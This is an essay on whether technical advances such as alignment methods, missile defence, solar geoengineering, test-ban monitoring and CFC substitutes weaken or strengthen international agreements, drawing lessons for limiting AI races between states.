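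Verification exposes cheating, so it helps an agreement hold, as green technology does. It fits none of the three categories because it changes neither the prize for racing nor the harm from a race. Verification hardware may also have increasing returns as more states install it. A state that installs it alone opens its data centres to inspection and learns nothing about its rivals. If many others have installed it too, the state can share a tested design and inspect them in return.

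Like adaptation, defences against misuse, such as more secure software or better screening for engineered viruses, limit the damage if dangerous AI spreads, so a state that has them has less to fear if an agreement breaks down. But they also make cheating less rewarding for its rival. When one state protects its power grid against AI cyberattacks, for example, the other has less to gain from racing to develop such attacks. Defences are therefore less likely to undermine an agreement when both states have them than when only one does.

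Alignment methods that developers can use while racing at full speed most closely resemble adaptation. As in the models of AI races, they make the danger less severe, so both cheating and the breakdown that follows become less harmful.

### Where the analogy breaks down

An alignment advance can act as both green technology and adaptation. If we apply the numbers from the pollution example to two states deciding whether to race, racing is worth 6 to the state that does it, and each state that races does 4 in harm to both. When the technology lasts, the lowest δ at which an agreement holds is the value of racing divided by the harm, minus 1.

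| Effect of an alignment advance | Value of racing | Harm from each racer | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance | 6 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Restraint becomes cheaper, race slightly safer | 5 | 3.5 | 0.43 |
| Restraint becomes cheaper, race much safer | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |

In the last two rows, states that hold back can get more out of safe AI, so racing adds only 5. The advance strengthens the agreement if it lowers the value of racing by a larger percentage than it lowers the harm, and weakens it otherwise. Nobody has measured either effect for a real alignment method, and the net effect may differ between states.

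The comparison also gives little reason to hold back alignment research today. Adaptation does damage only if it ends restraint that would otherwise have lasted, and the same is true of making an AI race less dangerous. In the pollution example, with δ at 0.6, two countries without adaptation can sustain an agreement and get 0 each. Lasting adaptation ends the agreement and leaves them with −1 each. But if they would have polluted anyway, adaptation improves their payoff from −2 to −1. Forgoing adaptation is worthwhile only if the chance that they would have kept an agreement is above 50%. The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development, so the chance that alignment research would destroy such an agreement is low for now.

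States that wanted to limit alignment research would also struggle to do so. Harstad and colleagues assume that countries can see each other's investments and punish any country that breaks the agreement, but alignment research takes place largely inside companies, and its results spread. When Harstad and colleagues let technology spread between countries, they find that large spillovers tempt similar countries to leave the investing to others. If the countries differ enough, spillovers can instead help, because a willing country's investment makes it easier for a reluctant one to comply. A state that found an easier way to meet a safety standard could similarly strengthen an agreement by sharing the method with the rival most tempted to neglect safety.

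The hold-up problem could also arise with AI. A state that had already lowered its safety tax or opened its data centres to inspectors might face demands for stricter limits because it could meet them more easily. States that expected a negotiation might therefore delay these steps. They could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to count them towards later obligations.

The analogy is weakest in assuming a repeated game. A country that pollutes too much this year faces the same rivals next year, whereas a state that reaches superintelligence first might never face punishment. Suppose δ is 0.6 and a state that cheats has a 40% chance of gaining a permanent lead before its rival can respond. Even if the lead brought no other benefit, the expected loss from a breakdown would fall from 3 to 1.8, which is less than the 2 gained by cheating. To restore the agreement, verification would have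 to reveal cheating early enough for the rival to catch up.

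## When have technical fixes weakened cooperation?

In the economists' climate models, protection against a shared danger can make an agreement harder to keep. Missile defence, solar geoengineering and "denatured" nuclear fuel let us check this against history, because each promised to reduce a danger that governments were also trying to control by agreement. Missile defence has the best-documented record of obstructing agreements, although several treaties succeeded despite it. The evidence that solar geoengineering has weakened cooperation is much thinner, and denatured fuel hardly affected the talks in which it came up.

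### Why the superpowers limited their defences

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each country could keep two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. On the day they signed the treaty, the two governments also agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers.

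The limit on defence made the limit on offence easier to accept. Each country wanted to be sure it could retaliate after a surprise attack, because that would deter the other from attacking. A modest defence could not stop a full-scale attack, but it might stop the few warheads that survived a first strike. Suppose a first strike destroys 90% of a country's warheads, and the attacker has 80 interceptors that each stop one warhead.

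| Warheads before the first strike | Warheads left to retaliate | Warheads that get past the interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 500 | 50 | 0 |

A country that wants at least 20 warheads to get through in retaliation must start with 1,000, but 200 would be enough if the attacker had no interceptors. A defence can therefore discourage deep cuts even if it works only against a weakened enemy, and it matters more as arsenals shrink.

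### The breakdown at Reykjavik

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles that would be based partly in space. The White House called SDI "our best hope of a safer world" in talking points from October 1986, which appear in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Reykjavik summit.

At that summit, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed halving their long-range nuclear weapons within five years and then cutting further, possibly to zero. Gorbachev would agree only if both countries kept the ABM Treaty for ten years and confined missile-defence research and testing to the laboratory. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination Reykjavik summit october 1986*, the Soviet military and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, insisted on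 keeping the treaty to prevent weapons in space.

In the State Department record of the talks, Gorbachev said that the Soviets were not trying to bury SDI. Reagan replied that he had offered to stay in the treaty for ten and a half years, during which both sides could do any research, development and testing it permitted. The two governments disagreed, however, about what it permitted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, the usual reading was that the treaty banned all development and testing of space-based defences. But in 1985, lawyers at the Pentagon and the State Department had concluded that the ban did not cover systems based on "new physical concepts", such as those in SDI.

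Reagan also offered to share the finished technology. Gorbachev did not believe him, and pointed out that the United States would not even share its milking machines.

The summit ended without a deal. Klein, writing for the History Channel's website, quotes both leaders' explanations. Gorbachev wrote that he could not accept eliminating weapons on Earth while opening an arms race in space. Reagan wrote in his diary that Gorbachev "wanted language that would have killed SDI" and added, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell."

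The dispute over SDI clearly ended the summit, but it may not have prevented a treaty. Politburo notes published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, show that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research by 30 October. By then, the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and remove key aides. The US military opposed even the narrower idea of abolishing ballistic missiles, and estimated that replacing them with conventional forces would be hugely expensive. A deal signed in Reykjavik might therefore have failed in Washington.

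### Did SDI also help?

In February 1987, Gorbachev dropped limits on the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) as a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December, and their countries later destroyed 2,692 missiles while SDI research continued.

The treaty is strong evidence that a missile-defence programme need not prevent disarmament, but Soviet leaders may have become less afraid of SDI by the time they signed. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had publicly urged them to drop the link between disarmament and SDI, arguing that an opponent could get round a space-based shield cheaply. They might not have signed if they had expected the shield to work.

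Gorbachev had a separate reason to want the INF Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*, he reminded his aides before the summit that they needed to get American Pershing II missiles out of Europe, and he compared the missiles to a gun pressed to the Soviet Union's temple.

Some of Reagan's supporters argue that SDI brought the Soviet Union back to arms negotiations. Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks in Geneva in November 1983, when the Pershing II missiles began to arrive in West Germany. They returned in 1985 for new talks that also covered space weapons. These supporters say that Soviet leaders feared a technological race they could not afford and offered cuts they would otherwise have refused. Gorbachev's proposals at Reykjavik fit the argument, since he demanded limits on SDI in exchange for cuts.

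But Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending to help his economic reforms. In January 1986, he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000, a proposal that the National Security Archive (2016) credits with setting the stage for both Reykjavik and the INF Treaty. Because he also proposed that both countries give up space weapons, we can't use the proposal to separate his fear of SDI from his other motives.

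SDI could have brought the Soviets to the talks and still prevented an agreement. A weapons programme is useful as a bargaining chip only if its owner is willing to trade it, and Reagan was unwilling to trade SDI.

### Leaving the ABM Treaty

In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which he said prevented the country from defending itself against small missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

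That treaty, which the two countries had signed in 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads. It would also have banned land-based missiles that carry several warheads. Such missiles give an advantage to whoever strikes first, because one incoming warhead can destroy several at once.

The damage was smaller than the dates make it look, because START II had never come into force. Russia's parliament had delayed ratifying it for years, partly because of NATO's expansion, American military action in Iraq and Kosovo, and the cost of new single-warhead missiles. When it ratified the treaty in 2000, it made Russia's participation conditional on the United States staying in the ABM Treaty. Missile defence therefore mattered to Russia, but some legislators may have welcomed an excuse to abandon a treaty they already disliked.

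Bush and President Putin continued to agree on cuts. In May 2002, three weeks before the American withdrawal took effect, they signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012, well below the START II limit. But the treaty had no inspections of its own and did not require either country to destroy warheads. It also allowed land-based missiles with several warheads, which are among the most destabilising nuclear weapons and which START II would have banned.

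Russia also began developing new weapons that could get past American defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile. When Putin presented them in 2018, he described them as a response to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. But formal arms control continued after the withdrawal. In 2010, the two countries signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and provided for inspections.

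### Golden Dome and the current talks

In January 2025, President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. Russia and China jointly called the plan deeply destabilising that May. In September 2025, Putin offered to respect New START's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. He warned that American preparations to put interceptors in space could undo the effort to keep those limits.

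New START expired in February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the US and Russian nuclear arsenals. By late September, the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement had still not begun, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

New START expired because it allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, not because of Golden Dome. Russia had also suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Trump wants China to join any new agreement. Averre (2026) argues in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* that this makes a deal harder because the three countries' goals and concerns conflict.

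The shield may still make a replacement more difficult. Lamb and Grego are among its critics in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the narrower aims of stopping strikes against the country's leadership and attacks by rogue states. But a shield for small attacks might also stop what remained of a larger arsenal after a first strike, as in the example with 80 interceptors. China has more reason to worry about this than Russia because it has far fewer warheads.

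The plan has not stopped the three governments from talking. The Trump administration surprised many observers by seeking discussions about nuclear cuts at November's summit in Shenzhen, though the prospects were low (Höller, 2026, *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won, a statement that does not limit any country's weapons.

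### Would people stop cutting emissions?

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. The most studied method is to spray tiny particles into the stratosphere, which would cool the planet much as a large volcanic eruption does. It would not remove carbon dioxide from the air or stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and temperatures would rise quickly if the spraying stopped while carbon dioxide levels were still high.

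Critics worry that the prospect of cheap cooling from solar geoengineering will weaken the will to cut emissions, and so weaken the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets. They often call this moral hazard, a term from insurance. Nobody has yet used solar geoengineering on a large scale, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments on how people respond to learning about it.

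In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to pay to offset carbon emissions, after telling some of them about spraying particles into the stratosphere. Those who were told paid for more offsets than the others, apparently because they saw the technology as a threat.

*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, which showed Facebook advertisements to about 340,000 people and measured whether they went on to support an American environmental group's work on cutting emissions. Messages about solar geoengineering or carbon dioxide removal had almost no effect in either direction. This was a realistic test of behaviour, but a brief advertisement may not change how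 anyone thinks about climate policy.

How researchers describe geoengineering may matter more than whether they mention it. *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi et al., 2019) compared several descriptions in a large American sample and found that presenting geoengineering as a major solution could reduce support for cutting emissions. Merk and Wagner used balanced information, so the two results are compatible. Politicians or companies that wanted to avoid emission cuts would probably not give a balanced description.

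In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups of players try to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the citizens, decided how much to contribute to ordinary emission cuts. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected moral hazard, meaning that citizens would stop contributing, and often avoided geoengineering even though using it would have left the group better off.

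*From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari et al., 2021) reviewed the wider debate and proposed replacing "moral hazard", a term from insurance, with the broader "risk-response feedback", because learning about one response to climate change could make people either more or less willing to support another. None of these experiments studied governments in climate negotiations. A government that faces high costs from cutting emissions has a stronger reason than an ordinary citizen to treat geoengineering as an alternative.

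### When the threat of a fix encourages cooperation

Solar geoengineering differs from adaptation because one country's decision to use it changes the climate for everyone. In *The Tuvalu Syndrome*, Millard-Ball (2012) uses game theory to argue that this difference could strengthen a climate agreement. A country that faces extreme climate damage might start geoengineering alone. If other countries fear the side effects, such as disrupted rainfall, they may cut emissions until that country no longer wants to use it.

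Suppose several countries could cut emissions together, at a cost of 3 and a benefit of 2 to each. Each would lose 1, so they do nothing. A low-lying island state then threatens to use geoengineering unless all of them make the cuts. If geoengineering would leave each other country worse off by 5, they prefer to cut emissions and lose 1. No country wants to drop out, because the island state would then use geoengineering.

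If the countries that have to be persuaded would each lose only 0.5 from geoengineering, they would rather accept it than cut emissions. The threat of geoengineering strengthens cooperation only if it would harm these countries enough that they prefer cutting emissions. A safer method could therefore be a weaker incentive to cut emissions, although it would do less harm if someone used it.

The island state must also be able to carry out its threat. Millard-Ball assumes that other countries cannot force it to stop, but a powerful country might do so with sanctions or military action. Governments would probably need a separate agreement on who may use geoengineering and how much to cool the planet. At the 2024 UN Environment Assembly, they could not agree even on a Swiss proposal to set up an expert group on the subject.

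### Fuel that could not make a bomb

In March 1946, the US State Department published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal, who led the committee's expert advisers. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), its main author was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

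The advisers thought inspections alone would fail if countries could own plants that made material for bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the dangerous parts of the industry, including all uranium mines. But they thought a complete international monopoly would be hard for anyone to live under, so they looked for activities safe enough to leave to countries and companies.

Denaturing would have made more activities safe. It meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight, so that the material still worked as reactor fuel but was hard to use in a bomb. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes, so reversing the process would require a large industrial plant.

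*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classed even large power reactors as safe if they ran on denatured fuel with a minimum of supervision. It estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons, which would give other countries time to respond. The international authority would have to make the fuel in its own reactors. Those reactors would also generate electricity, leaving about half of the world's nuclear power for countries and companies to run.

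The advisers warned that new discoveries might make denatured material usable in bombs and that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move. Many readers paid more attention to the promise of denaturing than to the warning. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report. According to the Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*, Oppenheimer baffled the members of a congressional committee when he explained the idea, and they regretted that there was no simpler way to safeguard peace.

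Twelve days after the report came out, 12 scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, issued a correction warning that a system of control based only on denaturing would not be safe (reproduced in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Some denatured material could still make a weapon, though a much less effective one. For other denatured material, a country would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough for a significant number of bombs. If it already had such plants, it might need only months.

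The scientists therefore advised against relying on denaturing to give even a year's warning unless there was reasonable assurance that no separation plants existed. Inspectors would still have to look for those plants, so denaturing could make their work easier but not replace them.

Denaturing later proved more useful for uranium than for plutonium. Most power reactors now run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot make a bomb without further enrichment, but the plutonium they produce can be used in one. In 1977, the United States revealed that it had successfully tested a weapon made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962 (Jones, 2013, *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium*). Little else about the test is public, and experts still argue over the plutonium's exact mix of isotopes.

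### Did overconfidence harm the plan?

Denaturing played little part in the plan's failure. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, told delegates that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing. The UN commission's reports allowed for national use of denatured fuel only if the method proved feasible.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about more basic matters. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, before the United States gave up its bombs, and wanted to remove the Security Council veto over punishing violators. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to keep the veto and have all atomic weapons destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the failure of the negotiations as overdetermined, since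 the two countries had conflicting interests around the world and increasingly mistrusted each other. They conclude that by mid-1946, the US administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

The mistake about plutonium could have mattered more if the plan had succeeded. Countries might have built up large stocks of power-reactor plutonium under light supervision, and the international authority would later have had to take control of reactors it had called safe. The United States began sharing nuclear technology in 1953 through its Atoms for Peace programme, without requiring international ownership of dangerous plants. Some American officials apparently still assumed that power-reactor plutonium was unsuitable for bombs. If so, confidence in denaturing did harm after the negotiations failed, by making looser controls seem acceptable.

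### Replacement, threat and premature confidence

A technical fix can weaken cooperation by replacing an agreement, by threatening the other side, or by winning people's confidence before it works.

The evidence that solar geoengineering replaces cooperation is weak, although it is the usual example of a technical fix doing so. Most experiments found that people did not reduce their own efforts, and no government has yet abandoned its climate targets because of the technology. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is moderate evidence of replacement, since he chose missile defence over an agreement that banned it, but he signed another arms treaty within six months. Denaturing was meant to replace only part of an agreement, by reducing what the international authority had to own, and its supporters hoped this would make the rest easier to accept.

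Missile defence is fairly strong evidence that a technical fix can threaten a rival. Gorbachev in 1986, the Russian parliament in 2000 and Putin in 2025 all made limits on offensive weapons depend on restraint in missile defence. Other disputes might have prevented agreement each time, and the INF and Moscow treaties show that missile defence does not always prevent it.

The threat of geoengineering in Millard-Ball's model strengthens cooperation because other countries can remove it by cutting emissions until the island state no longer wants geoengineering. Soviet leaders had no such option at Reykjavik, because Reagan wanted the shield as insurance even after both sides had given up their missiles. An alignment advance could cause a similar problem if it let one state use powerful AI in ways its rival feared, no matter what the rival agreed to. Sharing the method might help, but only if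 the rival believed the offer, and Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share the shield.

SDI is also the clearest case of premature confidence. Neither country had a working shield in 1986, and the United States never built the one Reagan had described, yet the two leaders gave up a possible deal over the right to test it. Confidence in denatured fuel was also premature, but there is only weak evidence that it harmed an agreement, because the scientists corrected the public's mistake before the UN negotiations began.

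## When have technical advances made agreements possible?

Some technologies have helped rival states accept limits, although missile defence obstructed several agreements. Instruments that detect nuclear explosions from far away shaped the test bans of 1963 and 1996. Satellite cameras let the United States and the Soviet Union cap their missile forces in 1972 without sending inspectors. In the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, however, governments set limits first, and research on ways to meet them grew afterwards.

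### The experts meet in Geneva

From 1946 to 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree whether a ban on nuclear weapons or a system for checking it should come first. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how both countries came to see an end to nuclear testing as a manageable first step. President Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists had agreed on how to monitor a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called this a delaying tactic but accepted the condition in 1958.

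Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. They agreed that pressure waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would give a good chance of identifying explosions in the air or under water, down to a yield of one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT). Underground tests were harder to identify because rock traps the debris, so a distant monitor must rely only on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

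The two sides therefore argued mostly about seismic stations. Scoville reports in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA declassified in 1993, that Western scientists first wanted about 650 stations to monitor one-kiloton tests, while the Soviets proposed 100. They then settled for monitoring tests of five kilotons or more. The Western estimate fell to between 160 and 170 stations, and the Soviets, who had calculated 130, accepted it. Between 15 and 20 of the stations would be on Soviet territory, each with at least 30 staff. Even this network would leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year that only a site visit could explain.

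The technical talks also gave each government evidence about what the other wanted. Many American delegates had arrived believing that the Soviets hoped to test in secret while a ban held back the West. Scoville says the conference changed the minds of all the Western representatives he discussed it with. The Soviets had pressed for a more sensitive system than the West proposed, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to do. They had also accepted both the principle of inspection and the presence of foreign observers on flights to collect debris.

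### One set of data, two conclusions

The Geneva experts had drawn their conclusions about underground tests from a single explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in 1957. New American tests in October 1958 gave seismologists another five useful records. The Americans concluded that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and scientists from the two sides met again in late 1959 to discuss the new data.

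They fitted different formulas to it. In both, *M* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

| Yield in kilotons | Magnitude, American formula | Magnitude, Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| 45 | 5.30 | 5.30 |

The formulas agree for large explosions and differ most for small ones, which were the hardest to monitor. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so the gap of about half a magnitude at one kiloton led to very different counts of earthquakes at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, and the Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000. Inspecting one in every hundred would mean 250 trips a year by the American count and 30 by the Soviet one.

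A theory about hiding tests made the dispute worse. Scientists at the RAND Corporation had calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity would weaken its seismic waves by a factor of up to 300, an effect called decoupling. A 300-kiloton bomb, 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, could then look like a one-kiloton test. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make no difference or might strengthen the signal.

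The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, had suggested the work on decoupling, but Hans Bethe, who supported one, also defended the theory. A contributor to Caltech's magazine Engineering and Science remarked that RAND researchers had made the greatest improvement in detection, by showing how to lower the monitoring threshold from 20 kilotons to about 5, and had then caused the greatest setback, by showing how to hide explosions from the monitors.

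Barth writes that each scientist's position in 1959 matched his nationality, although the Americans held a wide range of views about a test ban. He found no sign in the records that the American scientists had orders to disagree, or that the Soviets did not believe their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough to support both readings, and each side chose the one that suited its government. More research had also made agreement harder in the short run, because it showed that the first estimates were too optimistic.

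### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Negotiators spent the next few years arguing about how many inspections to allow. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the United States suggested 20 a year and the Soviet Union three. The Soviets withdrew their offer in 1961, complaining of "NATO spies". By February 1963, the Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets said they might accept two or three.

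In September 1962, American and Soviet researchers endorsed using automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", to monitor a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev welcomed the idea, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks. President Kennedy replied that his scientists would need far more than the two or three boxes on offer. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, did not think the boxes could replace inspections, because so little was known about earthquakes in the Soviet Union.

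The two governments then dropped underground tests from the treaty. A ban on tests in the air, in space and under water needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the text ten days later.

Detection technology helps explain which tests the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned, but fear of war explains its timing better than any advance in monitoring does. The Geneva experts had agreed in 1958 on how to detect most tests above ground, and Kennedy had publicly proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1961. The Americans and British wrote a draft treaty in August 1962, and the Soviets accepted it with two changes in July 1963. The Cuban missile crisis happened between those dates, and at the end of it Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other about renewing arms control.

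The treaty did not stop the arms race. American officials began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, the month they signed it.

### From an academic field to a global network

The argument over underground tests transformed seismology. In the early 1960s, the US Defense Department raised government funding for research in the field more than 30-fold, Barth reports. The dispute therefore led the government to fund much of the science that later negotiators relied on. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1996 governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear explosions of any size.

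The CTBT has its own International Monitoring System, with a planned 337 facilities that listen for waves in the ground, the sea and the air or sample the air for radioactive material. Engineers built most of it after 1996, and North Korea's tests gave them a chance to see how well it worked. The CTBTO (2013), the organisation that runs the network, published its estimates of where the first three took place:

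| North Korean test | Share of the network complete | Area containing the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | About 60% | 880 km² |
| 2009 | Over 70% | 265 km² |
| 2013 | Over 85% | 181 km² |

The treaty allows inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres, so all three estimates were precise enough to guide an inspection. The Arms Control Association attributes the improvement partly to the additional stations and partly to larger explosions. Seismic waves alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, and radioactive gas is less dependable evidence. A station in Canada detected some after the 2006 test, but a month after the 2013 test the network had still found none.

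North Korea announced its tests, so they are good evidence that the network can locate an explosion but weaker evidence that it can detect a secret one. A harder case arose in February 2026, when the United States accused China of conducting a secret test near its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, using a cavity to muffle the explosion. China called the accusation groundless.

The network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. It can reliably detect tests of about 500 tons or more, but Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, cites an estimate of only 3 to 15 tons by NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute. NORSAR could neither confirm nor rule out a nuclear test.

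Scientists now think decoupling works, though less well than RAND calculated. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the strongest effect on record, in a salt dome, cut a test's apparent yield by a factor of 70. In rock like that at Lop Nur, the factor is probably 20 to 40. If the 2020 signal came from a muffled explosion in rock, the explosion's true yield was therefore between 60 and 600 tons. That range fits the American accusation, but the signal could also have come from an earthquake.

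Seismologists have narrowed the uncertainty as far as they can from a distance, but an inspection might resolve the rest. The CTBT provides for inspections, and for formal requests that a government explain a suspicious event, but only once the treaty is in force. That requires ratification by every state on a fixed list, which includes the United States and China, and neither has ratified.

Researchers are still working on how to detect muffled nuclear tests, a problem RAND raised in the 1950s. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, October 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives that should help monitors recognise such tests.

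### Keeping warheads without testing them

A test ban stops a state's own tests as well as its rivals', and better detection does not reduce the loss of its own. The United States had long used tests to develop warheads and check that they worked, so some officials feared a permanent ban would leave it with ageing weapons it could not trust.

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. To do without tests, its weapons laboratories developed the Stockpile Stewardship Program, in which scientists examine old warheads, simulate explosions on supercomputers and run experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. In August 1995, President Clinton announced that he would seek a complete ban on nuclear tests. He later explained that he could do so because the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him that the programme could maintain the nuclear deterrent (Government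 Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1995).

Clinton also admitted that existing monitors would not reliably detect very small tests (White House, 1995) and promised more research on detection. A White House fact sheet listed stewardship as the first condition for American participation and the upkeep of modern weapons laboratories as the second. The laboratories therefore had a secure role under the ban, which probably made it easier for their directors to support it.

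An example with invented numbers shows why stewardship could matter more than detection. Suppose a government values a halt to its rivals' tests at 5, but imperfect monitoring reduces the ban's value to 4. The government loses 6 by giving up its own tests, so it would refuse the ban even if monitoring were perfect. If stewardship reduces that loss to 2, the government accepts even with imperfect monitoring. Stewardship therefore works like green technology in the climate models.

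Stewardship persuaded Clinton but not the Senate. The Senate held three days of hearings in October 1999. According to the Arms Control Association, they focused on whether the United States could verify the treaty and whether stewardship could keep US weapons reliable. Six former defence secretaries wrote that confidence in the warheads "would inevitably decline" over the following decades, and one opponent of the treaty read this into the Congressional Record. A senator who favoured ratification conceded that stewardship was imperfect but thought the country would be safer with the treaty. Ratification needed 67 votes and received 48, almost all from Democrats.

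Some of the technical doubts were reasonable at the time. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) notes that even in 2002 the stewardship programme was at an early stage, and nobody could be sure it would work. But the council's expert panel found that stewardship and monitoring had both turned out better than people expected in 1999. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' (2019) summary of the panel's report, the United States had no technical reason to resume testing.

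The Senate has still not approved the treaty, even though both main technical objections have weakened. The near party-line vote in 1999 suggests that many senators had other reasons to oppose it. By August 2026, the United States, Russia and China were all refusing to ratify it, and the United States and Russia had threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

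Even without a binding treaty, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. The technical work of stockpile stewardship lets American presidents continue the halt in testing, because they don't have to choose between testing and losing confidence in the warheads. It may also have made ratification less urgent, since the United States already has most of the benefits of a ban.

### What chemists knew before the Montreal Protocol

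In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in the other products because cheap alternatives already existed, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

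CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. Chemical companies, including DuPont, the largest CFC producer, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s and identified several promising compounds. But the compounds would cost more to make than CFCs, and companies still had to test them for safety and design equipment to use them. When the threat of further regulation faded around 1980, DuPont cut back the work.

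A company might stop there for economic reasons. Suppose a substitute costs a refrigerator maker three times as much as CFCs. The refrigerator maker will buy CFCs unless its competitors must also switch, so the chemical company has no market for the substitute and no reason to spend years perfecting it. A binding limit on CFCs creates that market.

In 1986, the year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont and the main American industry group began to support international limits. They had several possible motives. The scientific evidence was becoming harder to dispute, American companies feared that Congress would restrict them but not their foreign competitors, and DuPont had a good chance of leading the market for substitutes.

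Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and it restricted trade in them with countries that did not join. In March 1988, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996.

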